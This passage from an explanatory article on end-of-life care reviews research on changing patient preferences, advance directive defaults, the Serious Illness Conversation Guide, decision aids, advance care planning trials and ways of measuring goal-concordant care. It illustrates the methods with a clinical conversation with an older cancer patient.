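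A month later, 81% gave the same answer. During follow-up of up to three months, 32% changed their answer at least once, in both directions, and one patient switched at every interview. For the woman's oncologist, a month-old answer would therefore be fallible but much better than a guess. It would have been right for about four in five of these patients, whereas assuming the more common preference would have been right for only about half.

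Some changes of mind are improvements. A patient who stops wanting aggressive treatment after learning that her cancer is incurable may still have the same values. In Jabbarian's study, 29.2% of patients who didn't describe themselves as terminally ill changed their answer within a month, compared with 12.5% of those who did, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Murali and colleagues also found studies that linked changes to depression, hopelessness and psychological distress. A preference that appears during depression may deserve more caution because it could fade as the patient's mood improves.

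Changes may also become more common as the illness advances. *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer* found that 12 of 14 patients in the late phase of their disease changed their goals, compared with 4 of 15 in the early phase. New symptoms and events outside medicine, such as the death of a close relative, prompted some of these changes.

Some of patients' goals are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six aims were to them. Only 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important, while at least 80% were consistent about each of the other aims, which included comfort, independence and staying out of hospital. This makes decisions about resuscitation or more chemotherapy harder for doctors, because they depend heavily on how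 much the patient wants to extend her life.

The values and reasoning behind patients' choices may be more stable than the choices themselves. This seemed true in *Same, same, but different?* (Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman, 2021), in which older adults living at home ranked cards describing end-of-life priorities and then talked with the researchers about their rankings. A study that recorded only the rankings would have missed this. The review *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found four studies of general end-of-life goals. Three asked participants to rate preferences that the researchers had defined in advance, and then explored why these had changed or stayed the same.

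### When people adapt to disability

Patients can also be wrong about what they will want later. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs tends to think about everything she would lose, and less about the routines she would develop or the many hours she would spend thinking about something else. People who live with a disability have often made these adjustments. This process, called adaptation, may help explain why so many of the seriously disabled people in Albrecht and Devlieger's study rated their quality of life highly. A related mistake, called projection bias, is to assume that one's current preferences will survive a change in health.

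*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of research on people with several chronic diseases, found that most patients would accept treatments such as resuscitation, ventilation or continued dialysis in their current health, but fewer would accept them when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent. Adaptation could explain part of this difference, but the imagined states were probably also worse than the patients' real ones.

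Experience doesn't always make a burden easier to accept. In *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer*, Canadians who had experienced severe short-term side effects were less motivated to avoid them. But the same paper cites a survey in which breast cancer patients who had received more than six lines of treatment cared more about serious side effects than those who had received one.

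A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that many people come to value a disabled life more than they had expected. He can't promise that she will, since nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees didn't report a good quality of life, and he shouldn't use the possibility to dismiss her refusal. If a patient once wrote that she would rather die than depend on others, and she now does depend on them, her doctor should ask her again before following the document. If she can no longer answer, her old instruction may be the best evidence available, even though she wrote it before she knew what dependence was like.

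### Should comfort be the default?

Halpern and colleagues point out that defaults are often difficult to avoid, and that the usual default already favours prolonging life. *Default options in advance directives* (2016), which sets out the plan for the second trial, argues that most seriously ill Americans want to avoid burdensome treatment near the end of life but often receive it because nobody has objected. A form with comfort care already marked could spare many of them that treatment, and anyone who disagreed could cross that choice out.

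The claim about what most people want has some support. In Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, 69% of older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. But these respondents were imagining a very bad situation. When patients in the second default trial filled in the unmarked form, 49.5% chose comfort, as did 47% of Jabbarian's patients. In the first trial, 61% chose comfort, but their form listed it first, and people tend to choose the first option on a list.

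The share also varies between populations. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* tested similar forms with Chinese cancer patients. Only 16.3% chose comfort on a form with nothing marked. Pre-selecting comfort doubled that to 32.6%, but two-thirds of the patients given that form still didn't choose it.

These figures weaken the argument that a comfort default gives most patients what they want, since the size of the majority depends partly on the form. The other objection is that a pre-selected option steers people. Defenders of the default can answer that the usual practice of prolonging life also steers them, and with less warning, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks current practice is neutral. But a patient might take the pre-printed X as medical advice, although whoever printed it knew nothing about her. It also reverses the order of shared decision-making, because the recommendation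 comes before anyone has asked her what she wants. She might also wonder whose interests the X serves, given that the researchers had hoped a comfort default would reduce costs.

A wrong default can do serious harm, whether it favors comfort or life-extending treatment. The second trial did not show that a comfort default made patients' lives better. Such a benefit might have justified some steering toward comfort care.

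The remaining option is to require an active choice, with nothing marked in advance. This doesn't remove every influence, since one choice still has to be listed first. It can also push people to state a preference they don't have. In the study of frail older people, 8% said they didn't know how important extending life was to them, so a form should allow that answer and prompt a conversation when someone gives it. The extra effort of choosing didn't seem to put people off in the second trial, where 55% of patients returned the unmarked form, compared with 51% for the comfort form and 55% for the life-extension form.

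For patients who can answer, active choice therefore seems better than either default. Hospitals still need a rule for emergencies in which nobody has asked the patient, but they don't have to preselect that option on a form for someone who can speak for herself. A default that reminds clinicians to raise the subject unless they opt out is easier to defend, because it leaves the patient's answer open.

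### Asking in a way that allows for change

Neutral wording probably doesn't exist, but a clinician can check how much the wording affects a particular patient's answer. The clinician can give the chances of both surviving and dying, describe the benefits and burdens of each option in similar detail, and later repeat the question with the options in reverse order. If the answer changes, the patient's preference probably isn't settled, and they need to talk more before anyone turns it into a medical order. Software that puts the same question to many patients can randomise the order of the options and test whether it affects the answers. This is a useful precaution with chatbots, which could steer a patient over a whole conversation.

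Clinicians should also ask more than once, particularly after a new scan, a hospital stay or a change in what the patient understands about her prognosis. They should explain why they are asking again, because a patient who has refused treatment may otherwise think the clinician wants a different answer. Asking repeatedly until she agrees also steers her.

Each answer should be recorded with the date, the question, the patient's condition at the time and her reason. Suppose the woman in the oncology clinic turns down the second drug in April because she wants a clear head for her grandson's graduation in June. If her record contains only "prefers comfort", a doctor who sees her in July may assume her decision is final. If the date and reason are there too, the doctor can see that the graduation has passed and ask what she wants now.

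## How do clinicians find out what matters to a patient?

Patients may not know how to answer a doctor who asks "What are your values?" For *Co‐Designing Solutions to Improve Communication About Serious Illness During Hospitalisation*, Caven, Frew and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 13 patients and caregivers and 25 staff at a Canadian hospital network. They concluded that patients and families can find it hard to grasp what terms like "values" and "palliative care" mean in practice, so clinicians need plainer questions.

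The *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2023) is a widely used one-page script of such questions from Ariadne Labs, a research centre run by a Boston hospital and Harvard's school of public health. It gives clinicians wording for talking with seriously ill patients, ideally while the patient is stable and no decision has to be made that day.

### The Serious Illness Conversation Guide, step by step

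The clinician first asks permission to talk about the patient's health and what matters to her: "Would this be ok?" This gives her some control over a frightening subject. Ariadne Labs, in its *Reference Guide for Clinicians* (2017), also suggests telling her that the clinic has this talk with everyone at her stage of illness. If she says no, the clinician drops the subject for now but tells her that he will bring it up again. In the British hospitals that *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* (2026) describes, clinicians invite patients to the talk in advance and set aside a double appointment of 30 minutes.

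Next, the clinician asks the 78-year-old woman in the oncology clinic what she understands about her illness. Her answer shows him how far her expectations are from the medical facts. If she says the new drug will "finish it off", he needs to address that belief before he asks what she would go through to take the drug. He then asks how much she would like to know about what may be ahead, so that he doesn't withhold information she wants or force on her information she doesn't want.

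He shares a prognosis only after this, in as much detail as she has asked for. The script has one version for time, which he gives as a range such as weeks to months. Another describes what she will probably be able to do, which in heart or lung disease can be easier to predict than time. A third is for illnesses that might stay stable or suddenly get worse. He says what he hopes or wishes and what worries him, then stops talking. The prognosis comes before the questions about goals because it can change her answers. Ariadne Labs cites research in which cancer patients who expected to live at least six months chose more treatment than those who thought they had at least a 10% chance of dying by then.

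The clinician now asks about her most important goals if her health gets worse, so that he can fit the treatment to them. He also asks about her biggest worries. Talking about fears can be a relief in itself, and patients sometimes request a treatment out of a fear that the treatment won't address.

In the next part of the script, clinicians used to ask which abilities the patient couldn't imagine living without, as in the older version reproduced in *Patient and clinician experience of a serious illness conversation guide in oncology* (Paladino, Koritsanszky and colleagues, 2020). The clinician now asks which activities bring her joy and meaning. *Redesigning a Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2026) describes the revision, which drew on 59 experts and clinicians and 11 patients and caregivers, who wanted more room for hope. The new question probably also helps because the patient doesn't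 have to predict how she would cope with a disability, which people tend to do badly. But it gives doctors less guidance. If she is unconscious in intensive care and may survive with brain damage, knowing that she loves her garden won't help her doctor much.

For a preference-sensitive decision, the most useful question is how much the patient would go through "for the possibility of more time". The clinician then asks how much the people closest to her know about her wishes, because one of them may have to act as her surrogate.

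The clinician ends by repeating what he has heard, recommending a plan that fits it, and asking the patient how the plan seems to her. He might recommend a treatment, a meeting with her family, a referral, or nothing for the moment. Ariadne Labs advises clinicians to talk for less than half of the conversation and to use the patient's own words when they write it up.

### Asking how much a patient wants to know

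A patient who says she wants to know everything may not have thought about what that includes. Ariadne Labs suggests then asking whether she wants the doctor's best guess about how long she has to live, or is more interested in what her life will be like. A patient might badly want to know whether she'll be able to climb her stairs in July, but not want to hear how many months she is likely to live.

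Asking once isn't always enough. Paladino and colleagues surveyed patients whose clinicians had just used the script, and 26% said they received less information than they wanted. So clinicians should check again before the patient leaves and at later visits.

Some patients answer, "Tell my daughter." That is a legitimate preference, and the survey by Blackhall and colleagues suggests that it is fairly common in some communities, so the doctor shouldn't try to argue the patient out of it. But he does need to find out whether she wants her daughter to hear the details and pass on the gist, or to make the decisions too. He can ask whether she wants to be in the room and whether she would rather hear anything from him. He should record her permission to share the information, and ask again if her condition changes. A patient who can decide for herself normally still has to consent to chemotherapy,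 so she needs to hear at least what it would involve.

She can also still talk about her hopes and what she would put up with, which her daughter will need to know. She may guess a good deal from the questions, though. Ariadne Labs notes that patients asked about trade-offs realise that hard choices may be coming, even if nobody has given them a prognosis.

If the daughter instead takes the oncologist aside and says, "Don't tell my mother," he doesn't yet know whether her mother agrees. Ariadne Labs advises him to ask what the daughter is afraid of and how her mother has coped with bad news before, since the daughter may know something important. He then explains that he will ask her mother how much she wants to know and follow her answer, and that he has a professional duty to share the information if she wants it.

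A patient who says "I don't want to talk about it" may be terrified, in pain that day, or waiting for her son to arrive. The clinician can ask her why. The *Serious Illness Conversation Guide Aotearoa* (2019), New Zealand's version of the guide, has clinicians ask at the start whether the patient would like someone with her.

### When a patient says "do everything"

Suppose the oncologist sees the 78-year-old woman in April. She has agreed to talk, she knows that the first drug has stopped working and that the new one can't cure her, and she wants the general picture but no numbers. He has told her he hopes she'll have a good summer and worries she could be a lot weaker by the autumn. He asks how much she would be willing to go through for more time.

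"Do everything," she says. "I'm not a quitter."

He could take that as a yes to the chemotherapy. Instead he says, "Tell me what you're hoping everything would get you."

"June," she says. "My grandson graduates on the 14th, and I'm the only grandparent he's got left."

A clinician asks a patient what worries her most about the next few months. She takes a while to answer. She says the hospital stopped calling when her husband stopped his treatment, and she doesn't want the clinician to lose interest in her.

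He tells her he'll keep seeing her whatever she decides, then asks about the side effects she had last time. She says the sickness was bearable, but there were days when she couldn't follow the news, and she won't "sit there in June like that."

"So you want to be at the graduation with a clear head," he says, "and you need to know that we'll look after you with or without the drug. Have I got that right?"

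"And I want to be at home until then. Not in here."

"In that case I'd hold off on the new drug until after the 14th. If it helps at all, it'll take a while, and you could be having your worst days just when you want to be well. I'd like our palliative care nurse to visit you at home, and I'll see you every three weeks, as I do now. If you get an infection that a few days in hospital would probably clear up, I'd want to bring you in. We'll talk about the drug again after the graduation. How does that sound?"

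She asks whether the cancer will grow in the meantime. He says it may, and that if she waits, she might not be well enough for the drug in June. He also says he can't promise that the drug would hold the cancer back if she started it now. She thinks about it and decides to wait until June.

Her answers could have led to a different recommendation. If she had said she would put up with muddled days for a chance of another Christmas, he would have had good reason to suggest starting the drug now. An oncologist who recommends the same thing whatever the patient says is either learning nothing from his questions or not using the answers.

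Clinicians also need to ask what patients and families mean by other stock phrases. Ariadne Labs advises asking a patient who calls herself a fighter what she means by it, and a family hoping for a miracle what kind of miracle they have in mind.

The oncologist could instead have read her a list of treatments to accept or refuse: more chemotherapy, chest compressions if her heart stops, a breathing machine, a feeding tube. She had just said "do everything", so she might well have accepted them all. Her record would then list four treatment preferences but not the graduation, her fear of losing the clinic's attention or her wish to stay at home. Such a list also leaves out the likely outcomes, which mattered more than the burden of treatment to the patients Fried and colleagues interviewed. And it lets patients choose combinations that make little medical sense. According to Ariadne Labs,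 a patient who wants resuscitation but refuses a breathing tube has probably misunderstood what these treatments are.

A recommendation may give the doctor more influence than a menu of options would, and Ariadne Labs accepts that the way clinicians make a recommendation affects what patients choose. But this oncologist explained his reasons to the patient, so she could correct him if he had misunderstood her, as she did about staying at home. A patient who wants to see all the options can still ask for them. The oncologist still needs to ask her whether she would want resuscitation, because she has said nothing that settles it.

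### REMAP and the three-talk model

The Serious Illness Conversation Guide suits early conversations, but this oncologist had a decision to make, and he borrowed from two other methods.

*A Framework for Goals of Care Conversations* (Childers, Back, Tulsky and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method called REMAP. The letters stand for reframing the situation, expecting emotion, mapping out what matters to the patient, aligning with the patient's values and proposing a plan. Clinicians often use it when a treatment has failed, so it starts with the news that the old plan no longer works. The second step is there because patients who have just heard this news may not be able to think about goals yet. To align, the clinician says back what he has understood and lets the patient correct it before he proposes anything.

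REMAP has no fixed list of questions, so the clinician can follow the patient's lead, but using it well takes more skill than a fixed list would. Confidence is a poor sign of that skill. Brown and Hu-Collins cite research in which even physicians who felt sure they could address patients' concerns rarely responded with empathy when patients expressed emotion. Caven and colleagues say that training by VitalTalk, an organisation that teaches these conversations, is useful for practising empathic responses.

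*A three-talk model for shared decision making*, by Elwyn, Durand, Song and colleagues (2017), describes the other method. In "team talk", the clinician explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. In "option talk", the clinician and patient compare the alternatives and their risks. In "decision talk", they reach a decision that reflects what the patient now prefers, guided by the clinician's experience.

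Comparing the options is central to this model but largely absent from Ariadne Labs' script, which "de-emphasizes treatment decisions" (*The Serious Illness Care Program in Oncology*, 2022). If the woman had wanted to weigh up the drug for herself, she would have needed to know how many patients out of 100 like her benefit, for how long, and how many become seriously unwell. However, the three-talk model gives less guidance on fears, family and how much a patient wants to know. An oncologist with a real choice to discuss probably needs parts of both.

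### Preparing before the appointment

Patients can reflect on what matters to them before the conversation. When Caven and colleagues had workshop participants vote on priorities, giving patients time to do this got 22 votes, second to adding more structure to the conversation, which got 25.

Decision aids let patients compare their options beforehand. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined evidence from 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The table shows the main effects compared with usual care.

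| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Making an informed choice that fits one's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 |
| Having an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 |
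| Regret, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower (could be chance) | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher |

The first row implies that if 40 of 100 people would make an informed choice that fits their values with usual care, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. This effect is large, but the reviewers had only moderate confidence in it, while they had high confidence in the gain in knowledge. Using an aid during the appointment added about a minute and a half.

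It isn't clear how well these results apply to the woman in the clinic. The trials mostly concerned decisions such as cancer screening, heart treatment and planned surgery, where the options are well defined and most patients aren't close to death. Measuring whether a choice "fits one's values" also requires a questionnaire about those values, and an aid that influences the choice may influence the answers too.

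Other tools focus on goals. Kimura, Ruller and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)*, tested one that patients complete on a tablet in hospital. It has questions about their understanding of the illness, how much they want to know, and their worries and priorities. Patients also read about three fictional people and pick the one whose goals are most like their own. One character puts living longer first, another puts comfort first, and the third wants more time only if she keeps certain abilities and isn't in too much distress.

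Twenty-five patients in Ottawa, with an average age of 76, completed MyCare in a median of 32 minutes, though the slowest took 101. Nineteen said it helped them think about and understand what was most important to them, and 16 said it helped them think about the care they would want if their illness progressed. Their average score for engagement in advance care planning barely changed, from 4.11 to 4.20 out of 5. The study can't show much about whether MyCare affects engagement, because the patients started near the top of the scale and there was no comparison group. But as many patients felt less ready to talk to their doctor about care near the end of life as felt more ready.

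Patients also found the tool somewhat awkward to use, rating its usability at 64.7 out of 100, slightly below the average for websites and apps. Some needed a research assistant to help them read the questions or select answers, and several wanted to explain their answers in their own words. The woman in the clinic would have had the same problem with a form that let her tick "do everything" but not mention the graduation. In interviews with Kimura and colleagues, doctors said the patients' ranked values and goals were the most useful part, so a tool like this may work best as a starting point for the doctor's questions.

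### Testing the Serious Illness Care Program

Ariadne Labs' script is part of the Serious Illness Care Program, which also includes training for clinicians, reminders and a template for the medical record. In *Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology*, Bernacki, Paladino and colleagues (2019) tested the whole programme at a Boston cancer centre with 91 clinicians and 278 patients with advanced cancer. They randomised groups of clinicians to use the programme or carry on as usual.

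The conversations themselves clearly improved. In *Evaluating an Intervention to Improve Communication between Oncology Clinicians and Patients*, Paladino, Bernacki and colleagues (2019) examined the records of patients who died during the study. Clinicians had documented a serious illness conversation for 96% of those in the programme and 79% of those in the control group, and the first one took place a median of 143 days before death in the programme, compared with 71 in the control group. The content differed even more, with values or goals documented for 89% of programme patients and 44% of control patients. Most control patients therefore had a conversation on record, but often the notes included nothing about what mattered to them.

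Training alone may not be enough. The ASCO Post's *Can Communication Skills Training for Oncologists Improve Discussion of Goals of Care* reports on a trial in which 11 oncologists received a two-hour session and four rounds of coaching. Their goals-of-care discussions were no more frequent or better than those of 11 colleagues who received neither. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the reminders and template in the Boston programme may explain much of its results.

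Fourteen weeks after joining the Boston trial, 5.0% of patients in the programme had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 10.2% of control patients. For depression, the figures were 10.6% and 20.8%. The difference in anxiety persisted at 24 weeks, but the difference in depression did not. These were secondary outcomes with borderline statistical evidence, so they are better evidence that the conversations don't do lasting harm than that they treat anxiety.

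Some patients find these conversations upsetting at the time. Of the 93 patients who answered the survey by Paladino and colleagues, 28% felt more anxious after the conversation and 14% felt less anxious. 90% of clinicians thought the discussion hadn't made the patient's emotional state worse, so they may not always notice when it does. Even so, 79% of patients called the conversation at least somewhat worthwhile, and 65% of clinicians said they had learned something surprising about their patient.

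The programme had no significant effect on the trial's two main outcomes, goal-concordant care and how peaceful patients felt near the end of life. The Hospitalist's *Outcomes aside, patients deserve the conversation* explains that the researchers judged goal concordance by having patients choose their goals and later asking caregivers whether the care had met them. They could evaluate the two outcomes for only 64 of the 278 patients, partly because they needed surveys from close to the time of death.

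With so few patients, the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. If the 64 patients had been split evenly between the groups and half of the control patients had received care that matched their goals, the programme would have had to raise that share to about 80% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably have missed a smaller benefit, such as helping one more patient in ten get the care they wanted.

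## Does asking in advance lead to care that matches patients' goals?

The Boston trial was too small to show whether better conversations lead to care that matches patients' goals. Achieving this through advance care planning is harder, because months or years can pass between a patient's answer and the decision it should guide. Suppose the woman in the oncology clinic had filled in an advance directive at 68, when she was well. Seven things would have to go right for it to help her at 78. She has to form a preference about a situation she has never been in and state it, and someone has to record it. Ten years later, a doctor has to find the record. She must still hold the preference, it must apply to her present condition, and her doctors and family have to follow it.

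Small failure rates add up over seven steps. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the directive would guide her care in 0.9<sup>7</sup> of cases, or 48%. At 80% per step, it would do so in 21%. The steps aren't actually independent, since a hospital that files directives carefully probably reads them too. But if one step usually fails, the effort put into the others can be wasted.

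### The case against planning ahead

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, three American palliative care physicians, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), say they think asking in advance rarely leads to care that matches patients' goals. They divide the process into eight steps and find problems throughout. Patients' preferences change with their health, their finances, their doctor's advice and the burden they think they place on their family. Surrogates struggle to work out a present decision from an old conversation about a hypothetical one, and to set aside their own feelings. When a decision is needed, the directive is often missing, too vague to help, or too prescriptive to fit the situation.

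They also cite outcome studies. A 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews found no evidence that planning influenced end-of-life decisions or made goal-concordant care more likely. Five large randomised trials later found no meaningful differences in patients' quality of life, use of healthcare or goal-concordant care. Morrison told KFF Health News that decades of research show advance care planning doesn't work.

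An ineffective programme can still do harm. Medicare pays American doctors for discussions about future care and uses them as a quality measure, so hospitals may spend money on them that would do more good elsewhere. A completed directive can also discourage doctors from talking to the patient. According to Morrison and colleagues, this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff in overwhelmed hospitals based treatment decisions on written documents. Morrison and colleagues would rather have people name a trusted surrogate early, and have researchers work on preparing clinicians and families for the discussion when a real decision arises.

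The five trials are weaker evidence than they appear in the list. In one, the second default trial by Halpern's team, every group received an advance directive, so the trial can't show that planning is no better than usual care. Another didn't measure goal-concordant care.

Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling published a response to the critique, and GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, recommends reading the two together. Long before this dispute, in 2010, Sudore and Fried argued in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning* that the purpose of planning should be to prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions with clinicians when the time comes, instead of having patients decide prematurely. The critics want something close to this. In a GeriPal episode about the disagreement, the hosts were surprised by how much their guests agreed on.

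Some defenders say that planning is necessary but not sufficient for good care. This fits the chain, since improving one step achieves little if a later one keeps failing. But it also makes the claim hard to refute, because any null trial can be attributed to a failure at some other step. *The Limits of Advance Care Planning* (2021), a reply on the palliative care blog Pallimed, accepts much of the critique but asks what should guide care for people who are seriously ill and not yet in a crisis. Meier partly answers this in I.M. Matters' *Rethinking advance care planning* (2022), where she recommends concentrating on people who are already seriously ill and asking them to choose a surrogate. In the Catholic Health Association's *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism*, she adds that payment should reward continuing conversations with a clinician the patient knows.

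### A Melbourne hospital and 23 European ones

The best-known positive result comes from Australia. In *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (2010), Detering, Hancock and colleagues randomised 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over to usual care, with or without advance care planning. A trained nurse or allied health worker talked with 125 of the 154 patients in the planning group, usually with family present, for a median of an hour in total. Most of the other 29 left hospital before they could have the discussion. The staff filed the outcome of each discussion prominently in the patient's medical record and made sure the doctors knew about it. Over the next six months, 56 patients died.

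| Outcome among patients who died | Planning | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes known and followed | 25 of 29 (86%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Wishes unknown | 3 of 29 (10%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Wishes known but not followed | 1 of 29 (3%) | 2 of 27 (7%) |

Most of the difference between the groups came from whether anybody knew what the patient wanted. When doctors did know, they usually followed the patient's wishes in both groups, doing so in 33 of 36 cases overall. The outcome measure may exaggerate the benefit of planning because it counts a case as a failure whenever nobody knew the patient's wishes, even if the care happened to match them. The effect on families doesn't depend on that measure. Eight relatives in the usual-care group had symptoms of clinically significant depression after the death, compared with none in the planning group.

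In this study, one hospital tested its own programme. Two of the programme's leaders judged whether doctors had followed the patients' wishes, and they could probably tell from the planning documents in the record which group a patient was in.

The patients' answers also changed. Before randomisation, 74% of those in the planning group said they would want life-prolonging treatment. After the discussions, only three of the 108 who recorded wishes or named a surrogate wanted it unconditionally. Another 39 wanted it if the doctor expected a good outcome, and 39 refused it. The first interview recorded only yes, no or don't know, so many patients who said yes may have had conditions they didn't state. The facilitators may also have swayed patients. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. In the table, "followed" means that doctors followed the wishes they knew about, however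 the patient had arrived at them.

The large null trial, ACTION, used a programme with the same American origin. Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, randomised 23 hospitals in six European countries and enrolled 1,117 patients with advanced lung or bowel cancer. In the hospitals assigned to advance care planning, certified facilitators, mostly nurses, led scripted conversations averaging 93 minutes and offered patients a form to record their preferences. Most patients had only one conversation.

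Twelve weeks later, emotional functioning, the main measure of quality of life, had fallen by 1.8 points in the planning group and 0.8 points in the control group. The scale has a standard deviation of 10 in the general population, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The groups didn't differ in symptoms, coping, satisfaction or shared decision-making, but more patients in the planning group used specialist palliative care (37% against 27%).

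This is good evidence that planning doesn't make patients with advanced cancer feel better within three months, but we can learn little from it about whether they later received the care they wanted. Most were still alive at twelve weeks and many could presumably still speak for themselves, so few would have needed a plan by then. Korfage and colleagues acknowledge that goal-concordant care might have been a better main outcome, but say that nobody had a validated way to measure it.

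The trial shows that the process failed before an advance directive reached most patients' hospital files. Of the 396 patients who had a conversation, 147 gave the facilitator a copy of their completed form. When the researchers checked 365 hospital files from the planning group a year after enrolment, 37 (10%) contained an advance directive, compared with 3% in the control group. The Melbourne programme, by contrast, included filing the document and telling the doctors. The European researchers suspect that their programme suffered because it ran alongside routine care instead of within it.

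Some patients may not have wanted to plan. In the planning hospitals, 29% of the patients invited to join the trial did, compared with 56% in the control hospitals. Staff in the planning hospitals had also invited a smaller share of eligible patients (66% against 84%). Among patients who had the conversations and answered questions about them, 67% said the conversations were quite or very helpful and 16% said they were quite or very distressing.

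### Trials since the critique

Newer research hasn't settled the question, partly because much of it still measures early steps such as documenting preferences. Dijkstra, Muente and colleagues (2026), in *Advance care planning and care coordination for people with parkinsonism*, randomised 189 people with Parkinson's disease or a related disorder in seven countries. Half received a six-month programme in which a nurse coordinated their care and discussed future wishes with them. After six months, two patients in the programme and four in usual care had newly documented preferences about the end of life. Caregivers in the programme reported better quality of life at six months, but not at twelve.

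Here the process mostly failed before anyone could record patients' preferences. In interviews, many patients and caregivers thought it was too early to talk about the end of life, or avoided the subject for fear of upsetting each other. Some patients saw these decisions as the family's responsibility. Others were willing to talk but didn't want a written record because they feared someone would misinterpret it. The nurses found that some patients' cognitive problems already made the discussion difficult, so waiting until everyone felt ready would have left some people out.

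Nurses have done better elsewhere. The review *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care for Adults* (2026) describes an analysis of 672 patients from a randomised trial of nurse-led palliative care. In the nurse-led group, 45.1% had a conversation about the end of life, compared with 14.8% of the other patients, and 43.2% completed an advance directive, compared with 18.1%. So a programme can get more patients through these first steps, at least in cancer care, but the figures don't measure what happened when a decision had to be made. *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada* (2026), a review for cancer nurses, nevertheless credits planning with bringing care closer to patients' priorities, much as supporters of planning did before 2021.

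### Why goal-concordant care is hard to measure

Researchers can judge whether care matched a patient's goals only if they know what the patient wanted at the time and what the treatment was meant to achieve. Dying patients often can't fill in a questionnaire, and their relatives may remember selectively. Most patients in the Serious Illness Care Program trial were missing from its comparison of care with goals.

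A list of the treatments patients received isn't enough to show whether their care matched their goals. Doctors may drain fluid from one patient's abdomen to relieve pain, and from another's to find out why her blood pressure has fallen sharply. The first procedure fits a goal of comfort and the second a goal of living longer, but the billing record could be the same for both.

Researchers also use "concordance" to mean different things. In the trials that *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* (2025) reviews, it means that families and clinicians name the same goal for a patient. In one nursing home trial, this agreement had improved at nine months but not at three. But a daughter and a doctor can agree on comfort as the goal while the patient still goes to hospital every month, and they can agree on a goal the patient wouldn't have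 chosen.

A group at the University of Pennsylvania has tried to use ordinary clinical notes to measure whether care matches patients' goals. As a first step, Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2024) classified the goals themselves in *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients*. They chose 109 patients from three hospitals, all with at least a 50% predicted risk of dying within six months. Pairs of doctors in training searched the notes from six months before admission to six months after it for discussions of goals. The two readers then independently put each goal into one of four categories: comfort, maintaining or improving function, life extension, or unclear.

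They found 338 discussions, involving 85 of the patients, and agreed on the category for 75% of them. Some agreement happens by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call that substantial agreement, but the two readers still disagreed on one discussion in four. Together, these figures imply that readers choosing at random would have agreed about 24% of the time.

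After experts resolved the disagreements, 52 discussions (15%) remained unclear. In 23 of these, the clinician had written too little, which better notes would fix. In others, the patient or family was undecided, or the patient had several goals at once. One man said that he felt very unwell on dialysis, that he wanted to live, and that he didn't want dialysis that day. Recording this discussion as "unclear" is accurate, and forcing it into another category would make the data worse.

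The categories lose some information even when the readers agree. The researchers had planned a separate category for patients who wanted to live until a particular event, but merged it into life extension because so few discussions fitted. The woman waiting for her grandson's graduation would therefore probably count as wanting life extension, even though she put off chemotherapy to keep a clear head.

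Only 35% of the discussions were in notes set aside for advance care planning, so a doctor who looked only there would have missed about two-thirds of them. Of the 77 patients who had more than one discussion, 66 later had a different goal, most often comfort.

The second study, *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* (Auriemma, Song and colleagues, 2025), compared these goals with the care the same patients received after admission. The researchers split each patient's follow-up into periods, starting a new one whenever a clinician documented another discussion. This produced 398 periods with a median length of one week. Pairs of reviewers who couldn't see the goal classifications then classified the purpose of the care in each period, using the same four categories. They agreed 95% of the time (κ = 0.92), so the purpose of care was easier to identify from the notes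 than the patient's goals.

Care matched the documented goal in 50% of periods and conflicted with it in 19%. In the other 32%, the reviewers couldn't tell, most often because there was no earlier discussion to compare the care with or because the recorded goal was unclear. Depending on what patients wanted in those periods, the true rate of concordance could be anywhere from 50% to 81%. Mismatches were most common when the goal was to maintain or improve function (35% of those periods). This may partly reflect the method, since the reviewers had to choose one purpose for a treatment, and a treatment that keeps someone alive can also serve function.

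Of the 50 patients who died, 42 were receiving care that matched their latest recorded goal, but the last discussion took place a median of 2.6 days before death. Some patients may have made comfort their goal only once nothing else was likely to work, in which case the match partly reflects goals changing to fit the care. The notes are also clinicians' accounts of what patients said, and nobody asked the patients or families whether the classifications were right. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist who advises an American coalition on advanced illness, told a webinar reported by Palliative Care News in October 2026 that measuring goal concordance is "the next frontier" and should include patients' own responses.

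### Years ahead, or close to the decision

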